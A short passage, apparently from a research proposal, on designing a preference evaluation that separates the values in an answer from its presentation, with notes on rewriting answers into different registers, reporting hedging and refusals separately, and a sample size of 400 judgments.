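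Researchers could make the pairs with existing methods. The Community Alignment prompt produces answers that differ in values, and *EVALUESTEER*'s rewriting method could then put each answer into several registers. People would have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed an answer's position or dropped any content. Researchers would also need to report results separately for hedging, refusals and other borderline features.

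A test with only 400 judgments of separate pairs would be enough to distinguish Model A from Model B, because the margin of error on each percentage is at most about five points. The main expense would be recruiting real academics or managers. Developers who can't afford that can still publish the presentation-only baseline, which needs no new annotators.
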